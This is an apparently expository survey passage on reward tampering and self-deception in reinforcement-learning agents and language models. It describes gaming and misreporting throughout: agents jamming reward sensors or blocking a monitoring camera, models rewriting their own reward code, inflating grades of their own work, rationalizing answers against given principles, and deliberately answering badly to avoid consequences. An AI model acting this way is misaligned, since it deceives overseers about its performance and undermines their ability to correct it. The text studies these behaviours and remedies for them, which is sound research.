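Some aims, such as making people happy, are too vague for a designer to write down as a utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept the reward signal but treated each reward as evidence about a person's utility function, which the agent can't see. The agent tries to maximize that function rather than the reward.

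An agent that treats reward as evidence of what its owner wants can still have a reason to falsify that evidence. Suppose an agent is learning chess and doesn't know whether its owner wants it to win. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one in which losing is worth +1. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1, it will see a reward of 1 after a loss. Only the second function is consistent with that, so the agent will conclude that its owner likes losing, and it values this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

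Their remedy is to compare two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will actually see reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that an honest signal would be r, given what the agent now believes about the hidden utility function. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward r and every state s that might result,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

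In the chess example, this gives:

| Action | What the sensor will show (B) | What an honest sensor would show (C) | Allowed? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the position level | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose honestly | +1 with probability 1/3, otherwise −1 | The same | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose with the sensor jammed at 1 | +1 for certain | +1 with probability 1/3, otherwise −1 | No | 1 if it were allowed |

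The agent keeps the position level. It needs no list of forbidden tricks, because the jammed sensor can be detected by its overly predictable readings.

The agent can still learn under this constraint. If it loses honestly, it will learn from the reward which function is right, but it can't know in advance which way the evidence will point. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside gives a person no evidence about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk does. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes would violate the constraint.

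The result depends on several assumptions. B and C must agree whenever the sensor is intact, or the constraint would also rule out actions that don't tamper with it. At least one action must pass the test. The sensor must stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The designer must also supply the initial probabilities of the utility functions and give little weight to functions that directly reward a jammed sensor. The theory covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and extending it to longer tasks was left for later work.

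In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always went to a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate. The simulation confirms the calculation but doesn't show that anyone could find suitable probabilities for a realistic task.

### Tampering with beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguished tampering from the more familiar problem of an agent exploiting a badly written reward function. A tampering agent changes the process that produces the reward. It might rewrite the reward function, manipulate the people whose feedback trains that function, or falsify the function's inputs.

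They illustrated the last of these with an agent that earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area. The agent and its reward function share one camera, which shows only the agent's square and the eight around it. On one square, the agent can pick up a fake diamond, in effect a small picture taped to the camera. The agent gets the most reward by memorizing the way to the goal, covering the whole camera with pictures of diamonds, and walking there blind.

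Hibbard's remedy works here, because the agent still knows that the diamonds are fake. But if reward depends on what the agent believes, it might seem that the agent should tamper with its beliefs instead. Suppose it can either bring three real diamonds to the goal or alter its own mind, so that it later believes there are nine when there are none:

| Plan | Diamonds the agent now expects to be there | Diamonds it will later believe are there |
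|---|---|---|
| Collect diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Alter its beliefs | 0 | 9 |

Everitt and Hutter argue that an ordinary planner uses the middle column. It chooses based on its current beliefs, and according to those, altering its mind won't produce any diamonds. An agent would use the last column only if its designer made it predict and value its own future state of mind. Such an agent would have a belief-dependent reward, like the Bitcoin owner who enjoys seeing a green arrow.

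A causal analysis leads to the same conclusion about memory. An agent has a reason to control something only if that thing can affect the agent's reward other than through the agent's later choices. A memory affects a planner's reward only through the planner's later choices, so the planner's only reason to change a memory is to make it more informative. Like Good's theorem about free information, this argument ignores any pleasure or pain in the memory itself.

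Everitt and Hutter limit this claim to agents that plan with a model and say that the question may be subtler for model-free ones. Their caution is justified because a model-free learner doesn't evaluate plans. If its reward depends on its beliefs, reinforcement can train it toward false ones, as in the example of the report card on which every grade becomes an A+.

### Choosing what to be taught

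Many designs let an agent learn its reward function from people while it acts. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) showed that such an agent may steer which reward function it learns. In their example, a child will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10, and medicine a reward of 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor," so it asks its mother.

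Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking its mother. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. But asking her is the worse choice whichever career is right, since a banker would have 9 points instead of 10 and a doctor would have 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a certain loss of 1 point to get the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would prevent this. Let π be the agent's policy, h a complete history of what it does and observes, and R the reward function it ends up with. The learning process is unriggable if

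Σ P(h | π) × (the average R after h)

is the same for every policy. The agent's behavior then can't push the lesson in either direction on average. The process is uninfluenceable if R depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true:

| What the parents will say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
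|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker," father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | No | No |
| Each decides by a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| One coin toss decides for both | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

With separate coin tosses, the child can't favor banking, but it still picks its own career whenever its parents disagree. In another example, a coin toss decides which color an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

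Everitt and Hutter's chess constraint enforces something much like unriggability for a single action, since it requires the agent's average belief about the hidden function to stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the agent can't affect. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever people will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by forging the note if they had told it to maximize what they would have written had they never switched it on.

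They tested this by training agents with Q-learning in a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The correct career was the one the mother would name. When her answer would be "banker," the ordinary agent walked over to ask her, though it already knew the answer, and received a total reward of 9.5. The agent with the remedy went straight to the money and received 9.9.

The ordinary agent did worse when both parents would say "doctor." Until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it valued taking the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have left it with less than 1, so it took the money without ever asking, for a true reward of −0.1. The agent with the remedy earned 0.9. Like the person with the unopened bill, the ordinary agent avoids the answer, but it does so because the answer would change what counts as success, not out of dread.

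The conditions are hard to meet in practice. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

### When the world model is at fault

All these remedies rely on the agent's own predictions. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Likewise, an agent that mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds will cover its camera with them, even if it really does care about diamonds.

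A planner may also seek out such mistakes, as the Doom controller did when it learned to stop simulated monsters from firing. Everitt and Hutter reconcile this with their argument by noting that the whole agent gains nothing by fooling itself, though its planner can gain a high predicted reward by exploiting the model. They consider this less dangerous than other tampering because an agent with false predictions usually becomes ineffective.

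The remedies fail more completely if reward also trains the world model. The first agent chose honest work because it expected the box to get no work done. If reward strengthens whatever the model predicts before a high score, the model can learn to predict that the work gets done when the box is on. The box then appears to be worth 1 in both columns, and the agent uses it, believing that the work will get done. The chess constraint can fail in the same way. If reward makes the agent certain that its owner likes losing, C also predicts a reward of 1 after a loss, and the jammed sensor passes the test. Both designs therefore need the protected predictive part that Demski described.

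### Tests on trained agents

Recent experiments show that ordinary training can produce tampering in simple worlds. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when a box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put two boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a ten-step game without tampering would earn 0.9 and a thirty-step game with tampering would earn 1.7. Agents that took the whole game into account learned to block the camera.

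Farquhar and colleagues propose training each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, the overseer sees no use in it, and the reward for the second box comes too late to reinforce it. Short-sighted training made the animal in the grass ignore lions, but here the overseer considers later consequences on the agent's behalf. The method can't prevent tampering that pays off in a single step. In another of their tasks, cheating also returned when approval depended on simulated results instead of whether the plan seemed good.

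Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that ordinarily trained agents tampered in 91.5% of games. Agents trained with exact approval never tampered and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned imitation of it. The best agent trained this way didn't tamper either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. These were short trial runs, so the agent may have avoided tampering mainly because it had learned so little.

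The ability to tamper with its reward can also keep an agent from solving a task it could otherwise learn. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose reward came partly from keeping an internal need satisfied, and gave some of them an action that tampered with this reward. In a game called DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents solved the task without the extra action, and only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second game, all 20 agents solved the task without the action and none of 20 did with it, though the researchers had expected 6 to succeed.

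The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play Tomato Watering, a game in which an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini collected an apparent reward of 13.26 but scored 3.41 for tomatoes it had really watered. But the prompt didn't explain the aim of the game, so the model may not have known that it was falsifying anything. In a different game, one model seemed to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

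Models have also rewritten their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then altered their reward code in a new task without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, and further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behavior. The review rates this as weak evidence because the behavior was rare and ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks.

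## Do language models trained by reinforcement deceive themselves?

A model that rewrites its reward code is tampering with evidence, but it needn't believe anything false. To deceive itself, it would have to hold a false belief because reward favored the belief. Self-deception is hard to establish in a language model because what the model writes may differ from what it internally represents as true.

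Suppose a model writes a poor summary of a news story and grades it 100%. Comparing the summary with the story can show that the grade is false, but the model may not believe the grade. It may represent the summary as poor and have merely learned to write "100%". It may also have misjudged the summary, which would be a false belief but could be an honest mistake. The belief is motivated only if the reward for high grades caused the misjudgment.

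*Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes a statement. Its working definition accepts several kinds of evidence, such as the model having done well in training that required it to treat the statement as true. Another kind comes from a probe, a small program that learns to read some property from a model's internal activity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports the use of such probes by citing findings that models represent truth along roughly a single direction in their activity, and that pushing the activity along that direction can make them more truthful.

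Probes suggest that training can change how a model represents claims internally, as well as what it says. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, and their internal representations of the false claims came to resemble those of known truths. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept false facts placed in a special tag in the prompt. On facts left out of training, the rate of belief rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. An internal measure of whether the model was flagging a tagged fact as false fell nearly to zero.

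So a false internal belief is possible, and researchers can look for one. To show that reward caused it, they would also have to change the reward while keeping the evidence the same.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news stories in one sentence. Some models received their true score as the reward. Others also graded their own answers but still received the true score as the reward. The rest received their own grade as the reward. Both groups of self-graders had the same prompts, so any difference between them had to come from the reward.

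When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summary, inflating the grade paid off. A summary with a true score of 0.2 brought a reward of 0.2 if graded honestly, but 1 if Llama gave it a 1. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its true score stayed at about 0.05. Models rewarded with the true score reached a true score of about 0.20. The training rule helps explain why Llama didn't learn to summarize. It subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward, so once every grade is 1, it no longer reinforces good summaries more than bad ones.

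The average summary grade was 0.92 above the true score when the grade was the reward, and 0.55 above it when the grade had no effect. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives low scores to good summaries that use different words. On film reviews, which have clear right answers, grades used as the reward were only about 0.20 too high. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn a task while overstating its success.

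The reward clearly caused false statements. But Africa and Ting didn't examine the models' internal activity, and the easiest thing for a model to learn was to write a high number after any answer.

### Rewarding agreement

A model has more difficulty inflating its reward if it never states a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times. They treated its most common answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it.

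This worked surprisingly well at first. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. With the third, a difficult set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved.

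Then the model's reward jumped and its accuracy collapsed. It was writing almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because the reward depends on how often the model's answers match each other.

A calculation by Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows why the reward helps before it hurts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them with probability p. If it answers three times and the majority earns the reward, the average push toward that answer is

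push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is +0.048 when p is 60% and −0.048 when p is 40%. Training makes the more likely answer even more likely, which helps on problems the model usually gets right and hurts on the others.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference for an answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether the answer was correct.

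They also compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but the models failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. The agreement reward was one of the two that failed most slowly, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

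### Why more problems can make it worse

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on more problems led to collapse, although more experience usually corrects a learner. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, even though every run had the same number of steps. It was stable even on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was usually wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems but improved on other tests. The researchers think that so few problems change the model only locally, and that the extra confidence helps on problems where the answer it already favors is right.

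Ding explains the effect of size as a race. Some of a model's settings affect one problem, while others affect all of them, such as a general preference for a certain number. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so it settles on its own answer more slowly as N grows. The shared preference gets a push from every problem at once. If it grows large enough before the problems settle, it pulls them all to the same answer. In a simplified model, this happens when N exceeds roughly

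ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(0.096/push))

Here λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer, δ is the small accidental preference at the start, and 0.096 is the push's largest possible value. If λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, a model that starts with 60% confidence in its preferred answers collapses if there are more than about 660 problems. For a model that starts at 70%, the threshold is about 3,400 problems, and a model that starts above 79% never collapses.

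In a small network, removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the explanation. But the theory predicted which runs would fail no better than a forecast that every run would. Ding also tried rewarding variety in the answers. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it failed in another way and still lost accuracy.

A collapsed model may not believe that its most frequent answer is right. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and reward can make an answer habitual without changing any belief about it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a change closer to false belief. Models that repeatedly trained on their own text became steadily more overconfident while their accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy test would miss the problem. In one run, choosing the training text by the model's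 own confidence made the overconfidence worse.

### Letting something else decide

Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. Holding back 1% of the problems, with their true answers, was enough to show when to stop training. Another method took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model, so the answers used to score the model no longer changed during training. This was stable and worked about as well as the original method at its best. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers picked them by how often the model gave the same answer.

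*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the model's sharp drop in performance mainly to wrong majority answers, which were used as training labels. The share of majority answers that were correct kept falling before the drop, so each round of training made the next round's labels worse. Leaving out the wrong labels stabilized training, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), newer safeguards can detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. These reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

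A model can sometimes judge itself usefully if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own arithmetic, and its verdict was the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered. The share of puzzles it really solved kept rising throughout. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. Checking an answer here meant doing a definite calculation, and the correct result didn't depend on which verdict would be rewarded.

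A model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had seen a great deal of mathematics, could learn mathematics and science from rewards they generated themselves, but Llama models couldn't. The Llama models often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. Training one of them beforehand on more mathematics and on written-out reasoning allowed it to learn from such rewards too.

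### Excuses for a trained answer

Reward can also bias a model's reasoning when someone other than the model assigns the reward. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to write out its reasoning before answering. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests, and others for always recommending one kind of option: the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. They then gave each model a set of principles that called for the opposite behavior.

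As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly argued that they were still following them. One model was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit but had learned to prefer immediate payoffs. It took the immediate payoff and wrote of the later one, "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

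Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on the answer. But each response included its reasoning, and training favored the best of 16 responses over the worst, so reasoning that led to the rewarded answer could become more common even if it was poor. The models find reasons to set aside the principles, much as the Civilization player finds reasons to keep playing despite his plan to go to bed.

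Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose during training. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples from one of the tests, the ratings matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. Smaller models were worse judges, and the reasoning sometimes led one of them to approve an answer that it had rejected without seeing the reasoning.

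The effect may depend partly on the prompt. Except in the test with harmful requests, the prompt asked the model which option it thought was correct before taking it through the principles, which encourages it to make excuses for its choice. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The researchers used one small model, ran each experiment once, and had only about 60 test questions per setting. All the training also conflicted with the principles given later, which is unlikely at a real company.

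Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. A model could report its reasoning faithfully and believe every word, even though the reasoning was biased from the start. That would be close to self-deception, but a reader can't tell from the written text whether the model believes its reasoning or knows it is making excuses.

### Comparing the reasoning with internal activity

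In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such bias inside three open models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favored answer B. They counted a response as motivated if the model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint. They then set aside cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained probes on the models' internal activity.

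Before a model wrote any reasoning, the probes could partly predict whether its response would be motivated. Given one motivated case and one other, they scored the motivated case higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model finished reasoning, the probes did better than another model, GPT-5-nano, that read all the text. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama.

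In one test with Qwen, a probe identified the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Midway through, its accuracy dropped nearly to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. The hint was apparently affecting the model again as it approached its answer, although the text never mentioned the hint.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit what produced an answer, but weaker evidence of self-deception. An expert's opinion is a legitimate reason to change an answer, even if the model should have mentioned it. Mirtaheri and Belkin also didn't vary the reward, and they don't know whether the activity their probes detect causes the biased answers.

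A stronger test would combine the two studies by training a model as Howe and Carroll did and using a truth probe to check whether it represents "this answer follows the principles" as true. If that representation strengthened with the reward while the evidence stayed the same, the model would have a motivated belief. The experiments above show only that reward can produce false statements, bad habits and biased arguments, which a model could have whether or not it believed what it said.

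### Making overconfidence expensive

Language models tend to be overconfident in their own answers even when they aren't rewarded for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models and found them up to 26% more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user. Presenting the models' answers as if a user had written them improved the models' confidence estimates without further training. This overconfidence resembles that of the model that guessed "Maxwell" and then treated its own guess as evidence.

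Reward can also correct confidence directly. Suppose a model's answer is right 60% of the time. If its reward equals its stated confidence, it does best by claiming 100%. Under the squared-error rule from the lion forecasts, it instead loses the square of the gap between its confidence and the result:

Claiming 100%: average penalty = 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

Claiming 60%: average penalty = 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

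Honesty is again the best choice, but unlike the lion forecaster, the model also chooses the answer it assesses. If its reward consisted only of the penalty, it could give an answer certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence, and lose nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (squared gap)

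| Answer | Chance of being right, stated honestly | Average reward from the penalty alone | Average reward with 1 added for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second guess | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberate mistake | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the model honestly states a confidence of p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. By contrast, a common logarithmic penalty for dishonest confidence would give the best guess an average reward of −0.07, which is less than the deliberate mistake would earn.

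Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to consult. Some questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect:

| Model | Accuracy on this task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those tests |
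|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward made the model's confidence less reliable on other tests, while the new reward made it more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with a calibration error of 0.10 under the new reward and 0.26 under the ordinary one. Asking the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward, lowering its calibration error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

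Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge the ordinary model's answers. It did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 elsewhere, but it required a second large model. Separating acting from judging is therefore one solution, but a single model can do both if the reward for its confidence depends on the facts.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The method also needs correct answers during training. If the model's majority vote replaced them, the penalty would train it to predict the vote, and a model that always gave the same answer could report 100% confidence without penalty, even if that answer was wrong.

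### Rewarding a confession separately

In many tasks, nobody has a correct answer to check the model's against. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced an early method for getting models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. After answering, the model writes a confession that states what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model can't protect that reward by lying.

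*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, the one for the confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution would pass the tests 10% of the time, while a cheat would pass them 50% of the time. The model would then earn more reward on the task by cheating. But if the confession judge would accept a false denial 50% of the time and a true admission 90% of the time, the model would earn more reward on the confession by admitting that it cheated. Honesty can remain the better strategy even if the judge makes mistakes, as long as the truth is easier to demonstrate than the lie.

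OpenAI's researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. They asked the model for texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. A judge that can't count the words in a whole text can still check one sentence when the model points out that it is wrong.

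In other tests, models more often admitted after training that they had failed an objective by behaving badly, instead of saying they were unsure. Training made little difference when they had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which measured whether models deliberately answer badly to avoid a consequence. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so on purpose.

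The argument is weakest when a false claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself. A confession can report bad behavior, but it doesn't prevent it. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the questions in its confession honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

Models were more likely to leave a failure out of their confessions when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Confessions therefore work better against lying than against sincere error. A model that had deceived itself about the length of its sentences could honestly report that it had followed the instructions. A program that counted the words would correct this belief, whereas rewarding the model's honesty wouldn't.
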